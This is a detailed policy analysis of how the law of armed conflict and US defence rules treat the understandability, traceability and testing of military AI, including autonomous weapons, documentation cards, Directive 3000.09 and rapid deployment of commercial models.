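Some organisations hold that the law of armed conflict already requires more than the three texts do. One is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes that law. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues that nobody can lawfully use an autonomous weapon whose output they cannot understand, predict or explain, because doing so would be "tantamount to blind firing".

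The law forbids weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects he cannot limit. The argument is that if a weapon is so opaque that its user cannot tell what it will strike, he can do neither, so the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and careful use cannot make it lawful. Opacity may keep both the soldier who launches the weapon and the lawyers who review it before it enters service from knowing what it will strike. The ICRC is especially concerned about machine learning that can change a weapon's behaviour after an attack has begun, and about swarms, whose combined behaviour a commander could predict only as probabilities.

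The position covers only weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. It expressly excludes decision-support systems, such as the truck recogniser that puts flags on an analyst's screen. It probably also excludes a drone that merely follows a tank the operator has already chosen, since the ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it can lock on to a pre-defined target.

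The ICRC wants states to write the ban into a treaty, and it has changed its proposed wording. In October 2025 it proposed prohibiting weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "and" explain. Read strictly, that would include a weapon whose effects users can predict but not explain. The ICRC (2026) version refers to "unpredictable" weapons and replaces "and" with "or", which makes it doubtful that the ban would cover a predictable weapon. It also adds the weapon's "functioning" to its effects, which could mean its internal workings or just what it does.

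The ICRC's reasons give more support to a duty to predict what a weapon will do than to a duty to explain how it works. Suppose tests have shown that a weapon strikes only one type of naval radar, and its user releases it over a stretch of sea with no civilian ships. The user can direct the weapon and limit its effects without knowing how its software recognises the radar. The ICRC says that commanders must assess every possible strike in advance, and that they can do so only under strict limits on the targets and the surroundings. Commanders who know those limits and how the weapon behaves within them have functional understanding.

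Arthur Holland Michel went further in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). As UNIDIR (2021) summarizes it, AI should do what people expect and do it "for intelligible reasons". According to Marijan, Holland Michel prefers the word "understandability" to "explainability" because it takes account of what the human user can grasp. A correct explanation that only a programmer could follow would not make a system understandable to a platoon commander. Holland Michel accepts that nobody can anticipate everything a complex system might do, but still wants military systems to be highly predictable and highly understandable.

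In a reply that Marijan also reports, Nathan Gabriel Wood says he thinks this is the wrong requirement. He argues that a commander who knows when a system will and won't work, and acts on that knowledge, knows enough to use it ethically and lawfully. He says explanations are more useful to designers and troubleshooters, and may give users the false impression that the system is unlikely to make mistakes. Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who took a similar view of a system he used. The colonel was sometimes satisfied with traceability and did not need to know what every "neuron" was doing.

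Wood has support in computer science. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll argues that people can always understand software from its design and goals, and from its inputs, outputs and outcomes. He also holds that people can always examine and explain the mechanism, which is too optimistic about neural networks, but his main point does not depend on that. Commanders have long used equipment whose workings they could not describe, and Marijan grants that they can generally say how it will perform in various conditions.

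Wood's reply is right for known conditions, but it is hard to know when a system has left them. Marijan points to AI reconnaissance systems that perform well in Ukraine and are then sent to a desert. An enemy also has every reason to create conditions that the developers did not foresee, as the army in the example did when it moved its trucks on to the paved road. Knowing the reasons for a system's answers helps people predict its behaviour in cases that nobody has tested. Knowing only how the system behaves may well be enough for a defensive weapon that fires only at incoming missiles, but it probably is not enough for a recogniser in a contested city. In that case, an engineer should at least look for the reasons.

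Accountability is a separate argument for explanation. Marijan argues that after an unlawful strike, investigators need some degree of explainability to establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person misused it. Boothby argues that others can usually identify a person's mistake and learn from it, but that with AI this may not be possible quickly or at all. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the British campaign group Article 36, proposes making "explicability" a legal requirement for autonomous weapons and acknowledges that this would prohibit some kinds of system.

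Such a rule could also lead to deaths. Suppose the only truck recogniser that engineers can fully explain finds 80% of military trucks and wrongly flags 8% of civilian ones. On the road with 20 military trucks, it would flag 16 of them and 78 civilian trucks, where the opaque one wrongly flagged 20. A ministry that had to choose the explainable recogniser would put nearly four times as many civilian drivers under suspicion. The difference will not always be so large, and the comparison assumes that the opaque model's test scores hold on the road, which is in doubt. Still, the example is a good reason not to read an absolute duty to explain into clauses that do not state one.

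### Whether "appropriate" means anything

Nothing said so far establishes how much understanding the clauses require, and a sceptic can object that their wording never will. If understanding only has to be "appropriate" or "sufficient", a ministry can declare that whatever its staff happen to know is enough. It could even call an application "appropriately understandable" when nobody understands it, by deciding that the appropriate level is zero.

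The United States has answered a version of this objection. In 2016 its delegation to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons defended the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in a statement that the Defense Innovation Board later quoted. The delegation said that no single level could suit every weapon, and that the right level would depend on what the weapon does, how the operator interacts with it, how near civilians are, how quickly conditions may change and what is at risk. The statement was about judgment over the use of force, but the same factors affect how much the person judging needs to know.

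Lawyers are used to standards of this kind. A driver must take reasonable care, and although no statute lists everything this involves, she clearly must slow down near a school. Similarly, a court will expect more medical skill of a surgeon than of a passer-by giving first aid. What is reasonable depends on the person's role and the possible harm, and what is "appropriate" can depend on the same things. A clerk who uses the truck recogniser to estimate road wear needs to know little beyond its average error. A commander who acts on individual flags has to know how many are likely to be wrong in this traffic, where the testers measured the error rates and which failures they found. If she knows none of this, her understanding is not appropriate in any sensible reading of the word, so the requirement does rule some cases out.

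Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025), in *Context is Everything*, argue that NATO's principles need different interpretations in different contexts. An underwater vehicle that classifies possible mines works with noisy data and may have to act at once, so its operators need confidence levels they can read in real time. People who steer satellites away from debris often have hours or days, and can audit the calculation. Meerveld and Lindelauf sort military activity into five domains, five types of operation and three phases of conflict, which gives 75 contexts. Interpreting the principles for each context would take a great deal of work, and they warn that without clear guidance people apply the principles inconsistently.

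The comparison with "reasonable" is weakest on who interprets the standard. When a driver claims to have been careful, an independent court decides whether she was and publishes its reasons, which guide later cases. None of the three texts provides for anything similar. The ministry that has to comply also decides what compliance means, often in secret.

Outside bodies have not supplied the missing standard either. In March 2019 the ICRC acknowledged that it was hard to say exactly how much predictability the law requires of a weapon. It asked states for their views and cited the lack of clarity as one reason for seeking internationally agreed limits. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced Holland Michel's report, noted that it was still unclear how to measure or enforce the right thresholds.

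Boothby proposes that states set the thresholds themselves. National policy would specify how trustworthy each class of system must be, depending on its function and the consequences of failure, and testers would measure individual systems against that standard. He suggests that, on a scale of zero to ten, a system that informs a decision to use nuclear weapons might need a ten, and systems for other uses of force a high or very high score. His proposal depends on whether trustworthiness can be measured at all. A ministry could start more modestly by listing, for each role, the questions a person must be able to answer before using or approving a particular system. Measure G states a purpose that can guide such a list, because the answers must be good enough for the decision at hand. The US and NATO clauses state no purpose, so they leave more of the standard to whoever applies them.

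## Documentation that lets people trace a system

The US Department of Defense has applied its "traceable" principle mainly by asking project teams and contractors for records, such as worksheets, descriptions of data and models, and logs of versions and tests. These records can give the department procedural understanding of a system if it can obtain them and has staff who can read them.

### From six tenets to worksheets

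The Department of Defense's May 2021 memorandum restating its AI principles also set out six "foundational tenets" for putting them into practice. They cover governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, the life cycle of AI products, the requirements for new systems, cooperation with outside bodies, and the workforce. None mentions traceability or documentation. The life cycle tenet comes closest, since it calls for tools, policies and guidance for the whole acquisition of an AI product. The workforce tenet is also relevant because people have to be able to read the records.

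The memorandum gave a new working council 150 days to turn the tenets into a final plan, but it took about a year. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway in June 2022, according to the CDAO. The Pathway divides the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigns them to offices across the department. GAO says the CDAO provides the guidance while the military services and defence agencies do most of the implementing. The lines of effort that matter most for traceability are meant to produce tools and processes for each stage of a system's life.

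The Defense Innovation Unit, the part of the department that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, had already begun work on its own Responsible AI Guidelines in March 2020, a month after the department adopted the principles. It released them on 15 November 2021, as Vergun reported in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*. The guidelines divide a project into planning, development and deployment. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes worksheets for each phase, with questions that include who might be harmed and how. Vendors, the unit's programme managers and the military customer all have questions to answer. The unit's workshops use an imaginary fleet of pizza delivery drones as a practice case.

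Eleven vendors tried the worksheets in 2022. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* reports that some first answers were too short to show whether a project complied. The unit now suggests allowing about two to six hours for each worksheet, or 6 to 18 hours for all three phases, though risky projects may need much more. At 18 hours each, the worksheets for all 378 AI uses that the department had reported by February 2026 would take only about 6,800 hours, or a year's work for four people. Finding people with the necessary expertise is harder. Every project in the trial had a technical specialist from the unit and support from a team that knew the principles, and the unit considered this help integral to the results.

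The guidelines are not law. A contract can oblige a company to complete the worksheets, but the Defense Innovation Unit says the process succeeds when people have identified and recorded problems, even if they have not solved them. A vendor could therefore satisfy the process by reporting that its recogniser fails in rain, then deliver it without fixing the fault. Disclosure is a reasonable aim for a record, because vendors who expect a penalty for every weakness they admit will admit fewer.

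### Data cards and model cards

The CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit is broader, and the CDAO calls it the "cornerstone" of the Pathway. *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*, a set of Department of Defense slides, describes the toolkit as a living document and web application that incorporates the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets and lists more than 70 tools from industry. The slides also present it as a way to prepare for the reviews that Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires before development and again before fielding.

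Much of the toolkit's record-keeping relies on two short documents: a *data card*, which describes a collection of data, and a *model card*, which describes a trained model. Both formats come from civilian research. *Responsible AI* (2022) is a set of training slides from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that the department funds. It recommends both cards under the "traceable" principle and credits *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues.

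A data card typically records where the data came from, who collected it and why, who labelled it, and any changes made since. It should also describe the conditions the data covers and any known gaps. For the truck recogniser, it might record that the contractor photographed 10,000 trucks from drones on two test ranges, that half the trucks were military, that two employees labelled them, and that no pictures were taken in rain or at night.

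A model card typically lists the model's type, origin, measured performance, known biases and performance on unusual inputs. The recogniser's card would include the two error rates from its test report and show that the contractor built the recogniser by further training a publicly available image model.

These fields are common practice, but the department has not made a format mandatory. Lieutenant Sean Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer writing in a personal capacity in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), calls the data card in the department's test manual an excellent framework, but points out that the services can structure and label their data differently. If one service labels a fuel tanker "military truck" and another labels it "fuel vehicle", testers have to reconcile the labels before they can test one service's recogniser on the other's pictures. Courtney considers common standards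 for both cards the most effective single remedy.

### One recogniser's file

The table shows how the department's documents could cover each stage of the recogniser's life. The documents let each project decide much of the division of work, so the authors and readers listed are only one plausible arrangement.

| Stage | What the team records | Document | Likely author | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
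| Purpose | The task, the limits of intended use, the accountable official | Intake record, planning worksheet | Programme manager, with users | Approving official, lawyers |
| Data | Source, labelling, alterations, gaps | Data card | Contractor | Testers, auditors |
| Training | Type of model, ready-made parts, known biases | Model card, development worksheet | Contractor | Engineers, testers |
| Tests | Results for each version | Traceability matrix, model card | Government testers | Approving official, auditors |
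| Fielding | How people will monitor the system and check its outputs | Deployment worksheet, responsibility questionnaire | Programme manager, contractor | Unit's technical staff, auditors |
| Changes | New data, retraining, new test results | Updated cards and matrix | Contractor, testers | Approving official, investigators |

The records described in the first row matter for as long as the system is in service. At intake, the Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* has the team define the limits of responsible use, decide which automated steps need human approval, and name a senior official accountable for the legal, ethical and safety risks. If the team writes that the recogniser will turn a camera towards possible military trucks, and a unit later wants to send its flags straight to a missile battery, anyone with the file can see that nobody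 assessed the recogniser for that purpose. The team later updates the data card and checks whether AI suits the task, including whether a tool without AI could do the same job.

The *traceability matrix* is a table that links each version of the model to the tests it has passed or failed. Suppose the contractor adds winter pictures and retrains the recogniser. The new version finds 96% of military trucks, up from 95%, but wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones, up from 2%. On the road with 20 military trucks among 1,000, it still flags 19 military trucks, but it now flags 49 civilian trucks instead of 20. The share of correct flags drops from 49% to 28%. When analysts complain, an engineer can use the matrix to find which version introduced the extra false flags, and the data card to find what changed in its training. Without these records, she might spend weeks looking for a fault in the drones'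 cameras.

Someone has to keep the documentation current. The Department of Defense asks in its *responsibility flows questionnaire* whether a specific person or role tracks and certifies changes during development, and has the authority to order corrections and a full view of the system's inputs, outputs and test measures. It also asks whether the work would continue if that person were replaced. For later updates, it has teams schedule data collection and retraining, and budget for updating the cards and matrix.

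### What a complete file proves

If the recogniser's file is complete and accurate, an auditor can find out which pictures its makers used, who labelled them, which version is in service and what the testers measured. If the department has such auditors, it has procedural understanding of the recogniser and meets much of the "traceable" principle.

The file does not prove that the error rates hold on a particular road, or even that the model recognises trucks. In the case where the developers had photographed military trucks mostly on dirt tracks, an honest contractor could fill in every field of the data card without mentioning the road surface. The card has a field for known gaps, but nobody knew about this one. An auditor with access to the pictures might notice the pattern in an afternoon, so access to the data can be more useful than a good description of it.

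A file can also be complete without the operating unit learning anything from it. The Defense Innovation Unit wrote its worksheets for vendors, programme managers and others who develop or buy AI systems, so there is no particular reason a commander would see one. In its overview, the Department of Defense asks whether people with different roles and technical skills can obtain and understand the cards, but a team can answer yes without checking whether any operator has read one. Longer cards are not an obvious solution, since the Software Engineering Institute warns that more transparency can add complexity and is not the same as trust. Most operators would find one page on where the flags are unreliable more useful than the whole file.

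One question in the overview is whether the system automatically includes an explanation with its decision or output. This goes further than the principle the question serves, though a team may answer no.

### Records that contractors keep

The contractor initially holds most of the recogniser's file and may regard it as a trade secret. One vendor in the 2022 trial did not want to tell the Defense Innovation Unit how it checked for unintended bias, fearing this would reveal commercially sensitive information about its algorithm. The unit promised confidentiality and explained that it wanted a description of the measures the vendor used in training and deployment, not source code, which it said was "neither necessary nor sufficient" to answer the question. This resolved the vendor's concerns. The episode suggests that unclear requests cause some disputes over secrecy, although a vendor willing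 to describe its measures may still refuse to hand over its training pictures.

The department has much more leverage before it signs a contract than afterwards. Its overview therefore has buyers consider documentation, usage rights, data access and audit access when they write purchase requirements. The Defense Innovation Unit also wants this work included in the initial statement of work so that vendors can price it. Courtney proposes a binding instruction that would make data cards and model cards mandatory deliverables. He reports that the services have not adopted the toolkit uniformly, so a contractor can face detailed demands from one programme and few from another.

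Commercial licences complicate this because the department often accepts the seller's standard terms when it buys a product as a commercial item. Courtney says these terms can restrict use to particular programmes, users or environments. If the Navy bought the truck recogniser on such terms, Army testers might need a legal review before trying it on their own pictures.

Secrecy about training data can also undermine the tests. The department's test manual, as Courtney quotes it, requires test data that is "independent of the contractor's training data". If the contractor will not disclose what it trained on, testers who use existing pictures cannot be sure they have met this requirement. They can avoid this by taking new pictures after the contractor delivers the model, but this costs money and may be impossible for an enemy vehicle they have seen only in a few old photographs.

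Records of what happens after fielding are often the weakest. The Defense Innovation Unit found that the department often lacked the staff or tools to monitor vendors' systems and depended on the vendors to monitor themselves. The unit's military customers rarely budgeted for monitoring. Most vendors that reached the deployment phase were slow or reluctant to share how they ran and updated their models unless the government specifically required it. The unit knew of no AI audit of a deployed system anywhere in the defence enterprise. A contractor may therefore be the only party that knows how its product is performing. These findings come from one office's work with 11 vendors in 2022, so they do not establish how common the problems are today.

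### Commercial models with undisclosed training data

The difficulty is greatest with large commercial language models. Their developers generally do not publish the training data, and the department is usually one customer among many. Courtney reports that under the January 2026 AI strategy, the CDAO is to make the latest models available within 30 days of their public release. A team that has just documented and tested one version may have to start again on the next.

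The contractor may not have the information either. A company that sells the department a tool for summarising intelligence reports may have built it on another company's model, in which case it can document only its own additions. The truck recogniser has a similar but smaller gap, because its data card covers the 10,000 truck pictures but not the images used to train the public model that the contractor started from. Courtney proposes an "AI bill of materials" that would list every ready-made component with its origin and licence, alongside the cards, the training history and the results of security tests. This would show the department which parts of a system it lacks information about. It would also reveal legal problems, because some freely available models have licences that prohibit commercial or government use.

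This is hard to reconcile with the US understanding clause, where "appropriate" qualifies only the understanding that personnel must possess, not the "transparent and auditable" data sources. Data that a commercial model's developer will not show to anyone is neither transparent nor auditable, so on the natural reading of the text, the department does not fully meet its own principle when it uses such a model. The department could argue that its staff understand the model well enough from testing it, and for drafting routine letters that may be true, but the requirement for data sources would still be unmet.

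The CDAO has since added a toolkit for generative AI, including these models. It can help a team ask better questions, but it does not give the department a right to the answers. The department can still keep its own records, such as which version it used, what staff entered, what the model produced and how it performed on the department's private tests. With these, investigators could reconstruct how a model contributed to a bad decision, but not why its training led it to produce that output.

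New procurement guidance addresses part of the gap. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports on a memorandum of 20 October 2026 from John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy. When the department buys a large language model, it must now obtain enough information from the contractor to judge whether the model complies with the White House's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" principles. The memorandum includes templates with contract clauses that buyers can use and standard language on which documents bidders should provide.

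The guidance therefore requires the department to ask for documentation, and a vendor that wants the contract must provide some. Compliance with the White House principles is mandatory, but the department's components can tailor the language to the context and risk of each purchase. According to an attachment, the amount of information will vary, and more is generally available from sources close to the original developer. Harper's account does not mention any duty to disclose training data.

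The information also serves a different purpose from traceability. A developer might show that it had not built partisan judgments into its model without revealing how often the model invents a detail when it summarises an intelligence report. Because the guidance is about language models, testers who want to see the truck recogniser's training pictures still depend on what the department negotiated in that contract.

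## Testing that establishes capabilities and limitations

Records of how a contractor built a model can't show where it will fail if nobody has tested it. An instructor can teach drone operators that a tank classifier is unreliable in snow only after a tester has tried it in snow and counted the mistakes. For weapons, the main US rules on such testing are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but there is no public sign that the department has issued one, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

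### From an intended use to a written limit

Suppose a test team receives the attack drone whose onboard tank classifier takes over if the radio link fails after the operator has selected a tank. The figures below are invented, but a real team would have to take the same steps.

The team starts by writing down the intended use precisely enough to test. "Attacks tanks" is too vague, but testers can measure whether a drone "in daylight, follows the tank the operator selected for up to 30 seconds and strikes it, or breaks off if it loses the tank". This description also distinguishes losing the tank, which wastes a drone, from switching to a passing tractor, which may kill the driver. Directive 3000.09 calls the second kind of failure an "unintended engagement". The directive's definition of failure covers human error, jamming and decoys as well as faulty code, so running the classifier on a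 computer tests only part of what can go wrong.

Next the team chooses the conditions. With four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, three degrees of camouflage, and other vehicles either close by or far off, there are already 72 combinations. Each needs enough runs to mean something. If the drone fails with probability *p* on any one run, the chance of *n* runs in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually want to rule out every failure rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely, so they solve

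(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 60 runs without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 5%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, they need 300 runs without a failure. Flying 60 runs in each of the 72 combinations would take 4,320 flights, so the team will probably test most combinations on recorded video or in simulation and keep real flights for those that are common or dangerous.

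Some test runs should go beyond the intended use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update to the directive, defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as continuing to perform under varied conditions, including some outside the intended range. A team that tests only inside that range will not learn how close to the edge of the range the drone starts to fail.

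Then the team counts each kind of failure separately for each condition.

| Condition | Runs | Lost the tank | Switched to another vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, no other vehicle within 200 metres | 200 | 8 (4%) | 0 |
| Edge of a wood, no other vehicle within 200 metres | 100 | 15 (15%) | 1 (1%) |
| Open ground, other vehicles within 200 metres | 60 | 6 (10%) | 9 (15%) |
| Snow | 0 | – | – |
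| All runs | 360 | 29 (8%) | 10 (3%) |

The drone goes for the wrong vehicle in 15% of runs near traffic, but the manufacturer could truthfully advertise an average of only 3%. The average is low mainly because the team flew few runs near traffic. The top row shows no errors in 200 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At the edge of the wood, the drone switched vehicles once in 100 runs, so the true rate there could be nearly 5%.

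The last step is to write a statement that a commander can use. It might say to release the drone only in daylight and on open ground, with no other vehicle within 200 metres of the tank, and to expect the drone to lose the tank about once in 25 runs. It should add that the drone picked the wrong vehicle about one time in seven when others were near the tank, and that nobody has tested it in snow. The lack of snow testing is easy to leave out because it isn't a failure, but a commander who isn't told about it may assume that the drone works in snow.

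Even a good statement of a system's capabilities and limitations covers only the conditions the testers thought to vary. For example, one truck recogniser wrongly responded to dirt, a fault that testers would have missed if they had never varied the road surface.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires verification, validation and two kinds of testing for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers, however the department bought it. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still changing the design. Operational testing tries the weapon under realistic conditions of use. Together, these processes should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. They should also show that it either finishes an attack within the time and area the commander intended or stops and requests operator input, and that it is robust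 enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour.

The Department of Defense does not put a number on "sufficient confidence". In the directive's glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The directive assigns oversight of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. It also directs that official and the CDAO to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the department's AI principles. Well-written requirements would let a tester check whether the relevant personnel had an "appropriate understanding" of a weapon, but the directive itself contains no such requirement.

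The directive goes further than the "traceable" principle by calling for appropriate technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel" as well as transparent and auditable. This duty grows with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. But senior officials do not have to verify explainability separately before approving a weapon, so a programme is likely to put more effort into the points they do have to verify.

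Senior officials review a weapon twice. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the head of acquisition takes the place of the head of research. At the first review they check, among other things, that plans exist to test the weapon under realistic conditions. At the second they check that testers have assessed its performance and reliability under those conditions, including possible enemy actions. They must also confirm that a demonstration has shown engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that there is a way to monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use. A legal review precedes each decision.

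Many weapons do not need the senior review. The drone in the example is semi-autonomous because a person selected the tank, so it needs the tests but not the approval of the three officials. Nor is that approval needed for operator-supervised defences that shoot down missiles aimed at a crewed ship. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Horowitz (2025), adds that the directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack. When nobody approves each attack, a commander has to rely mostly on the test results.

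The line between the categories can be hard to draw. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which counts as a target that people have selected. If the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive, and the drones search for them one by one, it is unclear whether people have still selected the targets. Testers would need to know early, because searching for scattered tanks among other vehicles is a different task from attacking a formation in the open.

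The directive also excludes decision-support systems that recommend targets, because they are not weapon systems, as former Pentagon officials Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn explain in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. A drone that follows one tank is therefore subject to stricter testing rules than software that suggests hundreds of targets a day. The AI principles still call for testing such software within its defined uses, but they do not list what the tests must show.

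The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the testing duties, which are in a different part of the directive. A programme could therefore field a new autonomous weapon without the three officials' approval, but the directive's text would still require it to test the weapon first.

Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the department applies these requirements. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department still discloses little. Congress should know more, because a 2024 law requires an annual report to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous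 weapons through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

### The revision due in September 2026

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive, which dates from 2012, had never been on a fixed revision cycle.

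The deadline seems to have passed without a new text. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the existing two-stage review and treated revision of the directive as a remedy under debate. Horowitz and Kahn wrote about the directive on 14 October without mentioning an update. This is good evidence that no revision had been published by mid-October, though an unpublished one could exist. The Secretary must tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days and give his reasons, but the law as the Congressional Research Service describes it does not require him to tell the public.

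The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, which the panel finished on 10 June, would write the current review process into law and specify criteria for testing. A defence secretary could then no longer drop the review by rewriting the directive. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help testers because troops will encounter conditions that no test plan included. The bill was still a draft in mid-October.

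### The testers and their guidance

Under the directive, the CDAO issues guidance on how to test AI in weapons. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent official who checks the testing of major weapons, oversees standards for realistic operational tests and for retesting after changes.

The CDAO's frameworks distinguish four kinds of test: of the model alone, of the model inside a larger system, of the people working with it, and of all of these together in realistic operations. Each stage can reveal limits that the one before it could not. The drone's classifier might do well on stored pictures but worse on the drone, where vibration blurs the camera image. Even if it does well on the drone, a tired operator might select the wrong vehicle. The Director's office issued its own manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December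 2024.

NSPM-11 gave the department, working through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence until 3 October 2026 to submit standardised test methods for AI in national security to White House officials for review. The memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate", so contractors and researchers may never see some of the methods. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 separately requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department already uses. A common method would let one service understand another's test results, but people who know both the weapon and the enemy would still have to choose the test conditions for each weapon.

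The department now has fewer such people. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, saying that a review had found redundant functions. In 2026 the department's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate draft would meanwhile make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies.

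The cuts do not end operational testing, because the armed services still have to test their own weapons even without the Director's oversight. The cuts probably matter most after a weapon enters service. Under the directive, data collection and much of the retesting after updates happen "as directed by" the Director. With half the staff, the office can examine fewer updates, while contractors are producing more of them.

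### Which limits survive an update

The contractor might retrain the drone's classifier on 5,000 new pictures from the front and send the new version to the unit without changing the camera, the airframe or the rest of the software. The testers would then have to repeat some of their measurements, but their other findings would still hold.

| What the test report recorded | After the classifier is retrained |
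|---|---|
| The camera gives no usable picture at night | Still true, because the camera is the same |
| Separate software ends the attack after 30 seconds | Should still be true; a short check can confirm it |
| Nobody has tested the drone in snow | Still true, even if the new training pictures show snow |
| It loses the tank in 4% of runs on open ground | Unknown until testers repeat the runs |
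| It picks the wrong vehicle in 15% of runs near traffic | Unknown; the restriction should stay until new tests justify lifting it |

Limits that come from the hardware or from separate, unchanged software usually still apply after a classifier is retrained. Its error rates do not, even in conditions the update was not supposed to affect, because retraining changes the parameters behind every answer the classifier gives. When Shaya added images of some vehicles, for example, his radar network got worse at recognising the ones he had left out. Wood and Hamilton write that small changes to a model's dataset or training process can alter its behaviour significantly, often in ways that are hard to work out.

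A better overall score can hide such changes. Suppose the old version was right on 950 of 1,000 stored test pictures and the new one is right on 960. The gain of ten may consist of 40 corrected mistakes and 30 new ones. If most of the new mistakes involve tanks parked beside buildings, the update has created a limitation that operators have never encountered. Testers therefore have to compare the two versions picture by picture and condition by condition.

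Retesting a model on stored pictures is cheap and may take only hours, but the set gradually becomes less useful. A contractor who sees the results can adjust the model until it does well on those pictures, and the enemy will have changed its camouflage since they were taken. Testers therefore need to keep some pictures secret and regularly add new ones.

The directive's retesting rules suit older software better than neural networks. They require "appropriate" verification and testing of any change made after the initial operational tests, to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. They also specifically cover changes to a weapon's operating states, which for the drone might be searching, tracking, attacking and breaking off. If an update allowed the drone to go from tracking back to searching on its own, the whole system might need new operational tests. Retraining the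 classifier may change what the drone tracks, but it adds no state and no new path between states.

The general duty to test changes covers the retrained classifier, and the service that owns the drone must monitor whether changes call for more tests. How much retesting is "appropriate" is a matter of judgment, as is whether an autonomous weapon that has already had a senior review needs another. The Department of Defense requires a new review if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. A programme manager could argue that a retrained network is the same algorithm with new parameters. That argument would be weak if the network's error rates had changed, and the manager would have to rerun the tests to know whether they had.

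Measure I of the Political Declaration asks states to ensure, through processes such as monitoring, that self-learning or continuously updating systems have not lost critical safety features. The wording closely follows the directive's and has the same gap. An update could leave the drone's time limit and its ability to break off intact while doubling the rate at which it picks the wrong vehicle. A state that checked only the safety features could say it had met this part of measure I. But its commanders would have an out-of-date list of the drone's limitations, contrary to measure G, which requires them to understand those limitations. To satisfy both, the state has to measure the drone's error rates again and tell its users what has changed.

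Testing can't establish a model's capabilities and limitations if the vendor can change the model without telling anyone. When a commercial model runs on the vendor's computers, the version in use may not be the one the department tested a day earlier. NSPM-11 orders agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House presents this mainly as protection against vendors who might cut off or weaken a system in wartime, but it also gives testers a fixed version to test.

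### Thirty days to deploy a new model

The department's January 2026 AI strategy leaves little time for such testing. It directs the CDAO to arrange with vendors to have their latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes a vendor's ability to meet that deadline a main criterion for buying its models. NSPM-11 also calls for the most advanced commercial models to be available to national security staff "without delay".

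The 30-day rule mainly covers general-purpose models, especially large language models, and does not amend the testing rules for weapons. It sets a date but does not specify how much testing comes before it. In a month, a prepared team can run automated tests, check security and compare the new model with the old one on the department's own tasks. It could hardly plan, run and analyse a full operational test with real users for every way the department uses the model.

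Language models also need more testing than classifiers. The drone's classifier takes in one kind of picture and picks from a fixed list of answers, while a language model can take in and produce almost any text. Testers have to choose particular tasks, such as summarising intelligence reports, and count how often the model invents a detail. A good result on that task is little evidence of how well the same model plans a supply route. Horowitz and Kahn write that it is not yet clear what language models would add to autonomous weapons, and that using them would greatly expand the testing needed to prove that a weapon works.

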